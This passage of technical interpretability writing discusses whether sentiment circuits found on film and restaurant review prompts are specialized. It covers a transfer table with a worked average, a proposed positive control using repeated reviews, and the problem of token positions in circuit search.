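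| Source of the circuit | Tested on film prompts | Tested on restaurant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Film prompts | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Restaurant prompts | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The film circuit loses 10 points on restaurant prompts, which looks like specialization. But the restaurant circuit also does worse there. The average advantage on a circuit's own kind of prompt is

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.75}{2} - \frac{0.80 + 0.85}{2} = 0.$$

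The restaurant prompts are harder and the film circuit is better on both, so there is no sign of specialization.

The positive control could compare queries that repeat a demonstrated review with queries that contain a new one. The model can copy the label of a repeated review, but for a new review it may have to rely on what it learned about sentiment in pre-training. The researcher should first remove induction heads to check that only the repeated reviews depend on copying. If the circuits for these two kinds of query also transfer perfectly, the test is too insensitive to support a conclusion about films and restaurants.

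Token positions are a bigger problem in few-shot prompts than in the copying task. Makou and colleagues' search keeps or removes each connection at all positions at once. Two circuits could share a connection but use it in different places, one to carry information from a review to its label and the other from a label to the last colon. The circuits would transfer well despite working differently, so a few-shot study needs a search that treats these positions separately.
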